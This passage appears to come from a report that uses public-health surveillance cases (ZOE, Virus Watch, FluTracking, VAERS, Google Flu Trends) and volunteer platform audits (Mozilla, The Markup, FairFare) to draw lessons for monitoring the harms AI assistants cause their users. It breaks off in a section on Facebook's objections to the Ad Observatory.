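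ZOE changed its method on 21 July. ZOE's *COVID estimates updated as more people are being vaccinated* (2021) explains that its users had been vaccinated faster than the public, so its figure for unvaccinated people depended on a small and shrinking group. An apparent fall in cases in that group had pulled down the national total. The new method let ZOE count more users as newly sick, including people who reported less often. ZOE also began to accept rapid home test results and to weight users by age as well as vaccination. ZOE's *Hopes that wave of infections had peaked fade* (2021) gave the new figures and revised those for the week before.

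| New cases per day in the UK | Published 15 July, old method | Previous week as restated on 23 July | Published 23 July, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 17,581 | 30,572 | 36,250 |
| Partly or fully vaccinated | 15,537 | 16,617 | 23,769 |
| Total | 33,118 | 47,189 | 60,019 |

The revision raised the earlier week's total by 42 percent, with nearly all of the increase among unvaccinated people. The app had about a million contributors a week, but the estimate of 15 July used only 10,303 recent swab tests, while the new method used 33,507.

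ZOE pointed out that its new curve lay closer to the official surveys and to the daily count of confirmed cases. ZOE could already see those curves when it changed its method, which weakens this evidence. The daily count is also biased, because it depends on who decides or is required to take a test, as the statistician Kevin McConway noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest data from the ONS COVID-19 Infection Survey*.

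A fairer test came a week later, on 29 July, when ZOE's *UK cases stop rising* (2021) announced another plateau, at 60,480 cases a day. The ONS estimate for England was still rising in the week to 24 July, but fell from 1 in 65 people to 1 in 75 in the week to 31 July, Dawn reported. This time the app seems to have been right, about a week before ONS. Some lead was expected, because ZOE counted new cases while ONS estimated how many people would test positive, including those infected earlier. Still, ZOE had announced two plateaus in two weeks, and nobody could have known from the app alone that only the second was real.

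ZOE had to revise its method three times that year as its users became less representative of the public. In May, 89 percent of them had had a vaccine dose, compared with 67 percent of British adults. Adjusting for this raised one day's estimate from 1,615 cases to 2,782, according to ZOE's *COVID estimates revised after change to methodology* (2021). By September, only 5.5 percent of users were unvaccinated, compared with 27.1 percent of the population. ZOE therefore calculated the rate among unvaccinated people from the rate among vaccinated ones, using the app's own estimate of how well vaccines worked, according to its *Future-proofing our COVID estimates* (2021). Any error in that estimate would have caused an error in the case numbers.

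Volunteers who report on AI assistants could also become less typical of users over time. Answering questions about chatbots every week may make them warier than other users, and the monitor would then show harm falling among its volunteers while it stayed the same for everyone else.

### A cheaper study of the same epidemic

Fong and colleagues compared rates of positive tests in Virus Watch, a volunteer study of 58,628 people in England and Wales, with those in the ONS survey. They found a correlation of 0.91 between the two studies' rates in England from June 2020 to January 2023, although Virus Watch's peaks were lower. Virus Watch relied mostly on tests that people took because they had symptoms, and it added results from national records. It cost £4.89 million, compared with £988.5 million for the ONS survey.

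Correlation over such a long period is a fairly easy test, because any measure that tracks the big waves will correlate well. Over nine-week stretches, the median correlation was 0.75, and a quarter of the stretches had a correlation of 0.53 or less. A monitor meant to detect modest changes in an AI assistant would depend on this short-run agreement.

Virus Watch tracked hospital admissions poorly, and its curve missed every peak in the hospitals' own figures. It recorded only 642 admissions for COVID-19 among the 35,551 participants whose records it could link, and it had too few very old and medically vulnerable people. The AI equivalent would be a panel that tracks lost sleep quite well but provides almost no information about psychosis.

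### Correcting reports with a tested subsample

The trend in volunteer reports can match an independent measurement even when most individual reports are wrong. In a British pilot study described by Koppeschaar and colleagues, 294 people who had phoned a health line about colds or influenza received a swab kit, and about half sent back a sample. Only 16 percent of the samples contained influenza, compared with 26 percent in the national laboratory scheme, but both percentages peaked in the same week.

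Positive tests are much easier to report accurately than symptoms, because people can remember them and don't have to interpret them. Of the 30,601 infections that Virus Watch identified, volunteers reported 28,463 and linked records showed 29,609, so most must have appeared in both.

Researchers can correct symptom reports by giving some of the volunteers a laboratory test. They have to test people who don't meet the case definition as well as people who do, or they can find false cases but not missed ones. In this invented example, 10,000 volunteers report in one week, and every test result is correct.

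| | Volunteers | Tested | Positive | Estimated infections in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the case definition | 800 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 240 |
| Don't meet it | 9,200 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 92 |

The raw rate of illness is 8 percent, but only 332 people, or 3.3 percent, are infected. The case definition catches 240 of the 332, so its sensitivity is 72.3 percent. It correctly leaves out 9,108 of the 9,668 people who aren't infected, so its specificity is 94.2 percent.

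Researchers can use these two figures in later weeks, when they haven't tested anyone. The raw share is made up of infected people whom the definition catches and uninfected people whom it wrongly includes:

raw share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

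If the raw share rises to 11 percent the next week, the corrected share is (0.11 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.723 + 0.942 − 1), or 7.8 percent. A rise of about a third in the raw share therefore means that infections have more than doubled.

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If a cold is going around, specificity might drop from 94 to 91 percent, which would raise the raw share from 8 to 11 percent with no extra infections. The researchers therefore have to keep testing.

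The method also works poorly for rare conditions, because false cases far outnumber true ones. With a raw share of 6 percent, the corrected share is 0.3 percent if specificity is 94.2 percent and zero if it is 94.0 percent. Small subsamples can't measure specificity or sensitivity that precisely. In the example, the four positives among people who didn't meet the definition could easily have been two or six, which would put sensitivity anywhere from 63 to 84 percent.

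Who gets tested also matters. Of the 169,682 results that ZOE's users reported from tests the study had invited them to take, 1.1 percent were positive, compared with 3.7 percent of the 689,426 results from other tests. People who arrange their own test often have a reason to suspect infection, so a subsample of people who come forward would make the reports look more accurate than they are. Even the invited group was partly self-selected, since only a fifth of invitations led to a result.

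Researchers who can't test their own volunteers sometimes use test results from another group. *App-based COVID-19 syndromic surveillance and prediction of hospital admissions* describes how researchers did this for the Swedish version of the app, which had no link to health registers. They checked its symptom model against a separate set of people with test results. The resulting figures apply to the app's volunteers only if both groups describe their symptoms in the same way.

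### What could serve as the test for AI harm?

The crash reports that driverless car companies must file are a partial equivalent of the swab. AI assistants have nothing like it, but clinical interviews, transcripts and company records could each be used to check some kinds of report.

Clinical interviews are a suitable way to check reports of emotional dependence, depression or delusions. The clinician shouldn't know the volunteers' survey answers, and would have to interview some volunteers who reported no problem. Interviewing that group seems workable for dependence if it is fairly common. It would fail for delusions, because if 1 in 1,000 of these volunteers had them, 400 interviews would probably find none. Even when an interview establishes that someone is unwell, it may not establish that a chatbot is the cause.

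Reviewing transcripts works better when the fault is in the text, such as a wrong dose. Two reviewers can also independently judge whether the assistant agreed with something it should have questioned. Reviewers could then calculate how often volunteers notice such faults. This sensitivity may be low, since Cheng and colleagues' participants underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to decide things for them. But volunteers may hold back the conversations that matter most, and a transcript doesn't show what the person did afterwards.

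Researchers could use company records to check what volunteers report about their use, such as hours spent or late nights. The records would also show which version of the model each volunteer had, which most people can't report. Volunteers who download their own data can supply much of this without the company's cooperation. But the records measure use, not harm, and someone who talks to a chatbot late at night may work nights.

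Records of use are the easiest of the three to check repeatedly, and repeated checks may be more useful than precise ones. Suppose the share of volunteers who say they stay up late with an assistant rises from 8 to 11 percent after a newspaper story about chatbot addiction. If a fresh subsample shows that specificity has dropped, people have probably started to describe ordinary evenings differently. If specificity has held and the records show more late nights, the change in behaviour is real, although only a comparison group could show whether the assistant caused it.

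## What have these systems found first, and what have they missed?

Volunteer surveys can follow a known epidemic fairly well. A monitor of AI assistants would also have to reveal problems that nobody has recognised yet, early enough for someone to act. Seven cases from public health show how often volunteer surveys, spontaneous reports and automated systems that don't survey anyone have done this. In four of them, somebody outside the system noticed the problem first.

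### Loss of smell in COVID-19

In March 2020, British ear, nose and throat surgeons began seeing young, otherwise healthy people who had suddenly lost their sense of smell. They issued a press statement linking the symptom to COVID-19, and many patients emailed them. The surgeons replied with a link to a survey, which 2,428 people answered within a week, according to *Early recovery following new onset anosmia during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hopkins, Surda and colleagues, 2020). But hardly anyone could get a COVID-19 test, and only 15 of the 382 people who also completed a follow-up survey had taken one.

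The ZOE app, which launched in Britain on 24 March, could provide the missing comparison. Its developers had added a question about smell and taste after the early reports. By 29 March, 1,702 users had reported a test result, and 59 percent of those who tested positive had lost their smell and taste, compared with 18 percent of those who tested negative. By 21 April, 18,401 users in Britain and the United States had reported results, and Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020) found nearly the same gap, 65 percent compared with 22 percent.

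The first two columns of figures below come from the British users. The last is a calculation of how informative each symptom would be if 10 percent of people were infected and the tested users were typical.

| Symptom | Among users who tested positive | Among users who tested negative | Chance that someone with the symptom is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of smell and taste | 65% | 23% | 24% |
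| Severe fatigue | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| Fever | 34% | 24% | 14% |
| Persistent cough | 57% | 46% | 12% |

Cough was almost as common as loss of smell among infected users, but it was weak evidence of infection because so many uninfected users had one too. Menni and colleagues built a formula that converts symptoms, age and sex into a probability of infection. For a 40-year-old woman whose only symptom is loss of smell and taste, the formula gives 51 percent. If she has a bad cough, severe fatigue and no appetite but can still smell, it gives 37 percent. *App-Based Tracking of Self-Reported COVID-19 Symptoms*, based on 22,327 users of a German app, similarly found that fever and chills were more common in COVID-19, but that loss of smell distinguished it better from other infections.

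Tests went mainly to hospital patients, health workers and people who had been near a known case, so the tested users were not typical. Publicity may also have affected the answers. In Britain, the link between smell loss and a positive test roughly doubled in strength over four weeks of news coverage, perhaps because people who knew they were infected had learned what to look for. In the United States, the link was strong throughout and had no such trend, so publicity probably didn't create the link.

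On 18 May, the *Statement from the UK Chief Medical Officers* (2020) told people to isolate if they lost their sense of smell. The American and global health authorities had already added the symptom to their guidance, according to ZOE's *UK lists anosmia as official COVID-19 symptom* (2020). The app had produced numbers supporting the surgeons' suspicion in less than a week, but the British government took another seven weeks to act. The delay probably mattered because about half of the people in the surgeons' follow-up group never had a cough or fever, so the existing guidance gave them no reason to stay at home.

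### An epidemic that looked larger than it was

In the winter of 2009, a new influenza virus reached Australia, and laboratories and hospitals in New South Wales recorded far more cases than in previous years. FluTracking's volunteer reports correctly showed an ordinary season. Carlson, Dalton and colleagues (2010) compared the worst week of each year in several sources in *Online Flutracking Survey of Influenza-like Illness during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Australia*.

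| Worst week in New South Wales | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluTracking volunteers with fever and cough | 9.4% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Influenza cases confirmed by laboratories | 133 | 69 | 1,167 |
| Emergency visits for influenza-like illness | 374 | 170 | 1,024 |
| Influenza-like illness per 1,000 consultations with sentinel doctors | 73.7 | 62.8 | 74.3 |
| Staff absent from large employers | 1.5% | no data | 1.4% |

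Laboratories confirmed about 14 cases for each percentage point of volunteers with fever and cough in 2007, and 172 in 2009. The ratio rose because different people were being tested. Doctors were supposed to test everyone with an influenza-like illness early in the pandemic, but later mainly patients in hospital. Anxious people also went to emergency departments more readily. Few ill people go to hospital, so a small change in behaviour can multiply those visits. *Epidemiology of Influenza-like Illness during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, New South Wales, Australia* (Muscatello, Barr and colleagues, 2011) reports a separate population survey in which 23 percent of people had an influenza-like illness between July and September, and only 5 percent of those went to a hospital. If that share had been 2 percent in a normal year, visits would have more than doubled without any extra illness.

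Dalton and colleagues say that FluTracking detected this early in the pandemic. But Carlson and colleagues, from the same team, admit that people first distrusted the low figure because two other sources contradicted it, and they don't mention any decision that it changed. The figure gained credibility later because of estimates from elsewhere and because total deaths were no higher than usual. More of the people who died were young, however. FluTracking counted people with fever and cough, which couldn't show that the illness had become more dangerous for some of them.

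### Rare reactions to vaccines

Reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System led to the withdrawal of RotaShield in 1999. US regulators had licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The concern was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* reports five cases among 10,054 doses in the trials, not significantly more than in the placebo group.

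By late May 1999 the reporting system had received nine reports of intussusception in infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine. A follow-up study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, began in 19 states on 27 May. By 7 July there were 15 reports, and on 16 July the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to temporarily stop using the vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. In October a federal advisory committee withdrew its recommendation and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

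Fifteen reports did not prove that the vaccine caused harm. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, enough for 500,000 infants if each had the full three-dose course. At the normal frequency cited by Relias Media, 15 per 100,000, about 75 of them would get intussusception anyway. The reports justified an investigation, which produced the evidence. CDC eventually estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants (*Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*). Among 500,000 infants that would be 50 to 100 extra cases, so most cases had probably gone unreported. A doctor who vaccinated 200 infants a year would see one extra case every 25 to 50 years and would have no reason to suspect the vaccine.

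CDC acted before it had the answer partly because postponing vaccination was likely to do little harm. CDC noted at the time that the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Suspending a popular AI assistant on equally thin evidence would be much harder to justify, since people use it every day.

The same reporting system was slower to help with COVID-19 vaccines. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) among their patients and published them as case studies. Dai and colleagues explain that only later analysis of the reports showed the condition was concentrated in younger men. They argue that the system could have confirmed this sooner if analysts had divided the reports by age and sex as they came in.

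Counting reports separately by group can reveal an increase that the total hides. Suppose a system expects 100 reports of some condition a month, five of them from young men. If the risk to young men triples, they send 15 reports, and the total rises to 110, which is within the usual variation. But 15 reports from a group that normally sends five would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 months. To catch the increase this way, the analyst must either know which group to look at or test many groups and accept more false alarms.

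The public raised the problem of menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccination. Official questionnaires listed reactions such as fever and headache but left out menstrual changes. In early 2021, women began describing late or heavy periods on social media, and some reported them in the questionnaires' free-text boxes. *Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (Edelman et al., 2022) used data from a cycle-tracking app to compare 2,403 vaccinated women with 1,556 unvaccinated women. On average, the vaccinated women's cycles were less than a day longer after each dose than before, and the unvaccinated women's cycles didn't change appreciably.

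So the women had noticed a real effect, though it was small on average and may have been larger for a few of them. The app was a good way to check because its users had been recording their cycles before they were vaccinated and before the subject was in the news. A monitor of AI assistants could get similar records from people who already track their sleep or mood.

### Two hundred and thirty-six alarms in New York

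In November 2001, soon after the anthrax attacks, New York City's health department began collecting daily data from emergency departments. Hospitals sent each patient's age, sex, postcode and main complaint, and a program sorted the complaints into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, respiratory illness and "other". The system raised an alarm when complaints in a category rose too far above normal in the whole city, at one hospital or in one postcode. Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed its record on stomach illness up to August 2004 in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*.

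There were 236 alarms, 98 for the whole city and 138 for particular areas or hospitals. About three-quarters of the citywide alarms came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. Another probably reflected a real rise in diarrhoea after the blackout of August 2003, when food spoiled in refrigerators. Investigators couldn't connect any of the 138 local alarms with an outbreak.

Over the same period, the department learned by other means of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness, each affecting more than ten people. The system detected none of them. In 36, few or none of the patients had gone to an emergency department. In others, patients had gone to a hospital outside the system or had arrived over several weeks. Some patients had come in as a group that a nurse logged as "school incident", which the program couldn't assign to a symptom.

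One of the missed outbreaks affected 150 children at a grade school. Sixty-five of them went to the same emergency department, and a doctor there telephoned the health department that day. The hospital wasn't part of the system, so Balter and colleagues later added its data and reran the analysis. This produced an alarm for the school's postcode, with six cases of diarrhoea where 0.2 were expected. But the alarm ranked 25th of 138 local alarms by number of excess cases, and staff probably wouldn't have pursued it.

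The signal was weak partly because the system analysed vomiting and diarrhoea separately, which split the sick children into two groups, and partly because it mixed children with adults. Testing school-age children on their own gave a stronger result. But testing four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alarms a year to the existing 86 or so. Dai and colleagues suggest dividing the data in this way to help detect myocarditis, but here it would have more than quadrupled the work.

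Even the alarms that staff pursued seldom led to a diagnosis. Patients had usually gone home by the time anyone called the hospital, and emergency doctors rarely order laboratory tests for an upset stomach. In February 2004 the system recorded 1,803 cases of vomiting over two days, compared with an expected 1,487. The department sent 20 specimen kits to clinics and got samples back from ten children. Four tested positive for norovirus, but the results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm. Staff often waited to see whether an alarm would continue the next day, which delayed the early detection the system was built for.

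The data were more useful for the city as a whole. They helped the department follow the yearly waves and send doctors advice about testing and hygiene. At tense times, such as the 2004 Republican convention, they also provided some reassurance that there was no citywide surge of acutely ill patients.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated influenza-like illness from Google searches, without reports from volunteers or hospitals. Its engineers took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and selected the 45 whose popularity had best matched CDC's figures on visits to doctors between 2003 and 2007. Its estimates came out about a day after the end of each week, while CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

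*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends estimates with official figures over ten seasons. The table gives the share of medical visits that were for influenza-like illness in the worst week. New York's official figures come from the same emergency-department system that missed the 49 outbreaks.

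| | Official figure | Google's estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, autumn 2009 (revised model) | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| United States, winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, winter 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic almost completely. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google replaced the model that September with one fitted partly to data from the same wave. The new model did well that autumn but overestimated the 2012–13 season. Its estimate of total illness above the baseline that season was 2.7 times the actual figure, and it signalled the start of the season eight weeks early.

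The errors were easy to overlook because the estimates still rose and fell with the official figures. In 2012–13, the estimates accounted for 90 percent of the week-to-week variation in CDC's data. Tests on past data were also misleading. For New York, the original model accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the years used to build it, but only 3 percent afterwards.

Part of the reason is that, among 50 million searches, some will match past influenza by coincidence. People may make them only because it is winter, and those searches won't rise when an epidemic begins in April. Google attributed its overestimates in 2012–13 to news coverage. Its engineers had warned in 2009 that healthy but worried people might search for influenza, and Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, adds that journalists reported the inflated estimates, which probably led to more searches. But news coverage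 of one bad winter can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates had been too high in most weeks since August 2011. By then Google had also begun to suggest related searches, and later to list possible diagnoses when someone typed in a symptom. Both changes could produce more searches about influenza from the same number of ill people.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, covered 29 countries when Google closed it in August 2015. Anyone who monitors AI assistants by counting certain words in conversations could repeat its mistake of treating a change in what people type as a change in the problem being tracked. For example, an assistant that starts suggesting follow-up questions will change what its users type, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

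### What separated the successes from the failures

Four features might explain why these systems found some problems first and missed others: a distinctive sign, a way to report problems nobody thought to ask about, a denominator for calculating rates, and someone whose job is to follow up on reports.

| Case | Distinctive sign? | Open to unexpected problems? | Denominator | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
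| Loss of smell | Yes | No, developers added the question | App users | Laboratory tests |
| FluTracking in 2009 | No | No | Volunteers who answered | Comparison with other sources |
| Rotavirus vaccine | Yes | Yes | Doses given | Study in 19 states |
| Myocarditis | Yes | Yes | Doses given | Later analysis of reports |
| Menstrual changes | No | Only in free text | Users of a cycle-tracking app | Comparison with earlier cycles |
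| New York's emergency departments | No | No | All emergency visits | Staff, but few specimens |
| Google Flu Trends | No | No | All searches | None with the people searching |

A system needs a denominator, as the laboratory counts of 2009 show, but having one doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, since both failures had one. Google Flu Trends divided flu-related searches by all searches but was still wrong because the relationship between searches and illness had changed.

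A distinctive sign helped most in recognising a new problem. Few healthy people suddenly lose their sense of smell, and few infants have a blocked bowel, so a handful of cases was enough to arouse suspicion. New York had to find small clusters of vomiting in a city where hundreds of people vomit every day. FluTracking didn't need a distinctive sign because it compared total illness with earlier years, which is easier than detecting a new problem. Among possible harms from AI assistants, poor sleep and loneliness are common complaints, like vomiting, while a user's belief that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is more distinctive, like loss of smell. A monitor could expect to recognise that belief from far fewer reports.

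Free text matters most when the designers have guessed wrong about which symptoms to list, as they did with menstruation. ZOE asked its users about loss of smell only because surgeons had raised it, and without that question the list of symptoms couldn't have revealed it. A monitor of AI assistants could likewise gather early suspicions from therapists and teachers, then test those suspicions using its volunteers' reports.

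Follow-up helped only when investigators had enough evidence to tell whether an alarm was real. An analyst and a doctor reviewed New York's alarms, but without specimens they couldn't tell an outbreak from a coincidence. In the rotavirus investigation, the infants had been in hospital, so investigators could check their records. For an AI assistant, the equivalent evidence is the conversation, and investigators would have the same problem as New York if the user had deleted it before they asked for it.

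## What happened when volunteers monitored online platforms?

Volunteers have monitored YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Uber, and these projects are the nearest precedents outside health for a public monitor of AI assistants. Unlike influenza, each platform belongs to a company that can change the product, withhold data or shut out the people studying it.

### Users who test an algorithm together

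In September 2020, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and noticed that the preview showed only him. An algorithm chose which part of each picture to display. He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed him. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the algorithm was responding to McConnell's red tie, but swapping the two men's ties gave the same result. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but promised to rely on it less.

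In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases of users detecting and investigating an algorithm's harmful behaviour during ordinary use, which they call everyday algorithm auditing. They argue that users find problems that developers miss because users have more varied backgrounds and use the product in ways nobody planned for.

But the attention a problem gets may have little to do with its seriousness or the quality of the evidence. In January 2019, another user had noticed that the same Twitter algorithm cropped the heads of two women out of a picture but kept those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and Twitter changed nothing, although the people who raised the two problems had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues offer several explanations but leave the question open.

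Business owners suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They organised on Yelp's own forums and filed lawsuits that drew wide publicity, but never proved their case. Hotel guests proved that Booking.com's formula turned the worst possible ratings into a score of 2.5 out of 10, but they got little publicity, perhaps because they had less at stake and no way to talk to one another on the site.

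Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so they couldn't include problems that nobody posted about. Anyone could also repeat the Twitter tests in a minute, but nobody can test for a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot that way, and people would be unlikely to post about it.

### Counting regretted videos

A reporting form can collect complaints that would never go viral. In 2020 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed it, and 1,662 of them (4.4 percent) sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

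Reporting was spontaneous, but the extension also measured exposure by counting how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who never reported anything. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to them, and 9.6 of every 10,000 that they had searched for. The first rate is about 45 percent higher, although Mozilla gives the difference as 40 percent.

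This finding depended on the count of videos watched. Recommended videos made up 71 percent of the reports, but YouTube has said that recommendations account for at least 70 percent of viewing time, so the share of reports alone does not show that recommended videos were more likely to be reported.

The difference in rates doesn't prove that the algorithm chose worse videos. Mozilla had been campaigning about YouTube's recommendations since 2019, and volunteers who shared its suspicions may have been quicker to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate was also 60 percent higher in countries where English isn't the main language. Mozilla thinks YouTube has a bigger problem in those countries but accepts that reporting habits may also differ.

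Mozilla deliberately set no case definition for "regret" so that volunteers could report problems it hadn't thought of. Research assistants checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's rules. Based on their judgments, Mozilla estimates that YouTube should have removed, or at least not recommended, 12.2 percent of the reported videos. The rest probably included some videos that upset people without breaking a rule and others that people simply disliked.

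The volunteers also seem to have failed to report most of the rule-breaking videos they saw. If 12.2 percent of the reports about recommended videos were justified under YouTube's rules, that is about 1.7 justified reports per 10,000 videos watched. YouTube estimates that about 17 of every 10,000 views are of videos that break its rules. So if the volunteers' viewing was typical, they reported roughly one such video in ten. The comparison is crude, because the research assistants may have been more lenient than YouTube.

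Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, which raises all of its rates. The cutoff is sensible for people who have forgotten about the extension, but it also discards long periods in which a volunteer saw nothing to regret. An influenza survey would count those periods as healthy weeks.

### Random assignment among volunteers

Mozilla's second study tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. Mozilla added its own "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomized what the button did. Comparing people who chose different buttons themselves would have been misleading, because someone who blocks a whole channel may have been getting more unwanted videos than someone who clicks "dislike".

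Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes six groups of volunteers. In four of them, a button for rejecting videos sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback. In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing, and the sixth group had no button. Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

The researchers then measured how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to ones a volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgments rated the rest. In the control group, about 2.3 percent of later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. Gizmodo reported how much each kind of feedback reduced unwanted recommendations.

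| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If the largest reduction applied to the 2.3 percent, unwanted videos would fall from 23 to 13 per 1,000 recommendations.

The volunteers weren't typical YouTube users, but this doesn't undermine the comparison, because they had all volunteered before chance put them into groups. Each group therefore had about the same mix of people. For each volunteer, let *Y*(1) be the share of unwanted recommendations with a working button and *Y*(0) the share with a dummy button. Nobody can observe both for the same person. But the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the other groups would have experienced with the dummy, so:

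difference between group averages ≈ average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among the volunteers

Selection bias affects both averages equally here, so it drops out of the difference.

The result may still not hold for everyone else. Suppose a button prevents 50 percent of unwanted videos for experienced users and 20 percent for others, and both groups initially see the same number of unwanted videos per person. If experienced users make up 80 percent of volunteers but only 20 percent of all users, the experiment will correctly find a 44 percent reduction among volunteers, but the reduction among all users would be 26 percent.

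Random assignment also doesn't prevent bias in every later analysis. Mozilla found that volunteers with its button gave feedback 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But the button may have pushed some people past 50, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

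YouTube objected to how Mozilla defined success. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out entire topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is reasonable, since someone who rejects one horror video may want to see others. The objection is less convincing for the button that is supposed to block a channel. After volunteers used it, videos from the rejected channel still made up about 0.1 percent of recommendations, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group.

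### Records that don't depend on complaints

Both Mozilla studies relied on people noticing a bad video and pressing a button. The Markup, an American news organisation, instead collected data automatically in its study of Facebook. Its Citizen Browser app opened each participant's Facebook account one to three times a day and copied the links, groups and pages that Facebook was promoting. Software removed names, photos and comments before anyone saw the data.

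The Markup planned to pay a nationally representative panel of 1,200 people (The Markup, 2020). It recruited just over 1,000, and about 95 percent of the people it approached didn't join (*How We Built a Facebook Inspector*, 2021), so a panel of 1,000 would require about 20,000 invitations. Many people didn't trust the app, and others couldn't use it because it required Chrome on a desktop or laptop computer. The panel was unbalanced in several ways.

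| | Panel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 51% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 16% |
| No education beyond high school | 16% | 38% |
| Voted for Donald Trump in 2020 | 28% | 47% of votes |

The panel's figure for Trump includes people who didn't vote, and without them it would be 31 percent. Some of the other gaps probably arose because volunteers needed a computer. About a quarter of Black and Hispanic households relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12 percent of white households. A monitor of AI assistants that worked only on computers would miss many of the same people, and weighting could correct only part of the error.

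The panel's imbalance hardly mattered for some findings. The Markup (2021) says that Citizen Browser found Facebook still recommending political groups after the company had told Congress it would stop. A few clear examples are enough to show that a company has broken a promise like this. But estimating how many Americans saw the recommendations would require a panel that resembled the country.

Volunteers can also supply records from before the monitoring began. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with a union of rideshare drivers in Colorado. When a driver connects an Uber account, the tool retrieves the driver's whole ride history, including what each passenger paid. Just 45 drivers supplied records of 76,625 rides dating back to 2017, which gave the researchers a baseline of several years almost at once. Donated chat histories could provide a similar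 baseline for monitoring AI assistants.

On average, Uber kept 30 percent of the fare. Its share peaked at about 44 percent around 2021–22 and fell to about 24 percent in 2024. The researchers left out rides on which Uber's fee was negative, for example because of a discount, so the true average was somewhat lower. Drivers who were asked to guess Uber's share said 55 percent on average, but the actual figure for those drivers was 33 percent. They were right that Uber kept more than the 21 percent they considered fair, but a survey of their impressions would have overstated Uber's share by two-thirds.

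The drivers also prevented a design mistake. The researchers first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers warned that passengers might complain and that Uber could then close the drivers' accounts, so the team switched to Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data with the worker's permission.

### From data to a law

The Colorado union failed to get a transparency law passed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the companies' lobbyists, who could quote internal data that nobody else had. The union had FairFare's results by the time the governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required rideshare companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received.

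FairFare's contribution is hard to judge. Two union officials told the researchers that the data had helped them negotiate and influenced the bill's wording. But Calacci and colleagues couldn't trace any phrase in the law to their data, and the law doesn't limit Uber's share. They also suspect that the officials were reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, which included a part-time organiser for the union.

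Averages were less useful to the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides where Uber kept 80 percent or more. Calacci and colleagues also noticed that when the data didn't support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for other data that did. A campaign group can recruit volunteers who wouldn't trust a university, but it has a reason to prefer some results.

### Facebook's objections

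Volunteers for the Ad Observatory, a project run by researchers at New York University, installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran the project.

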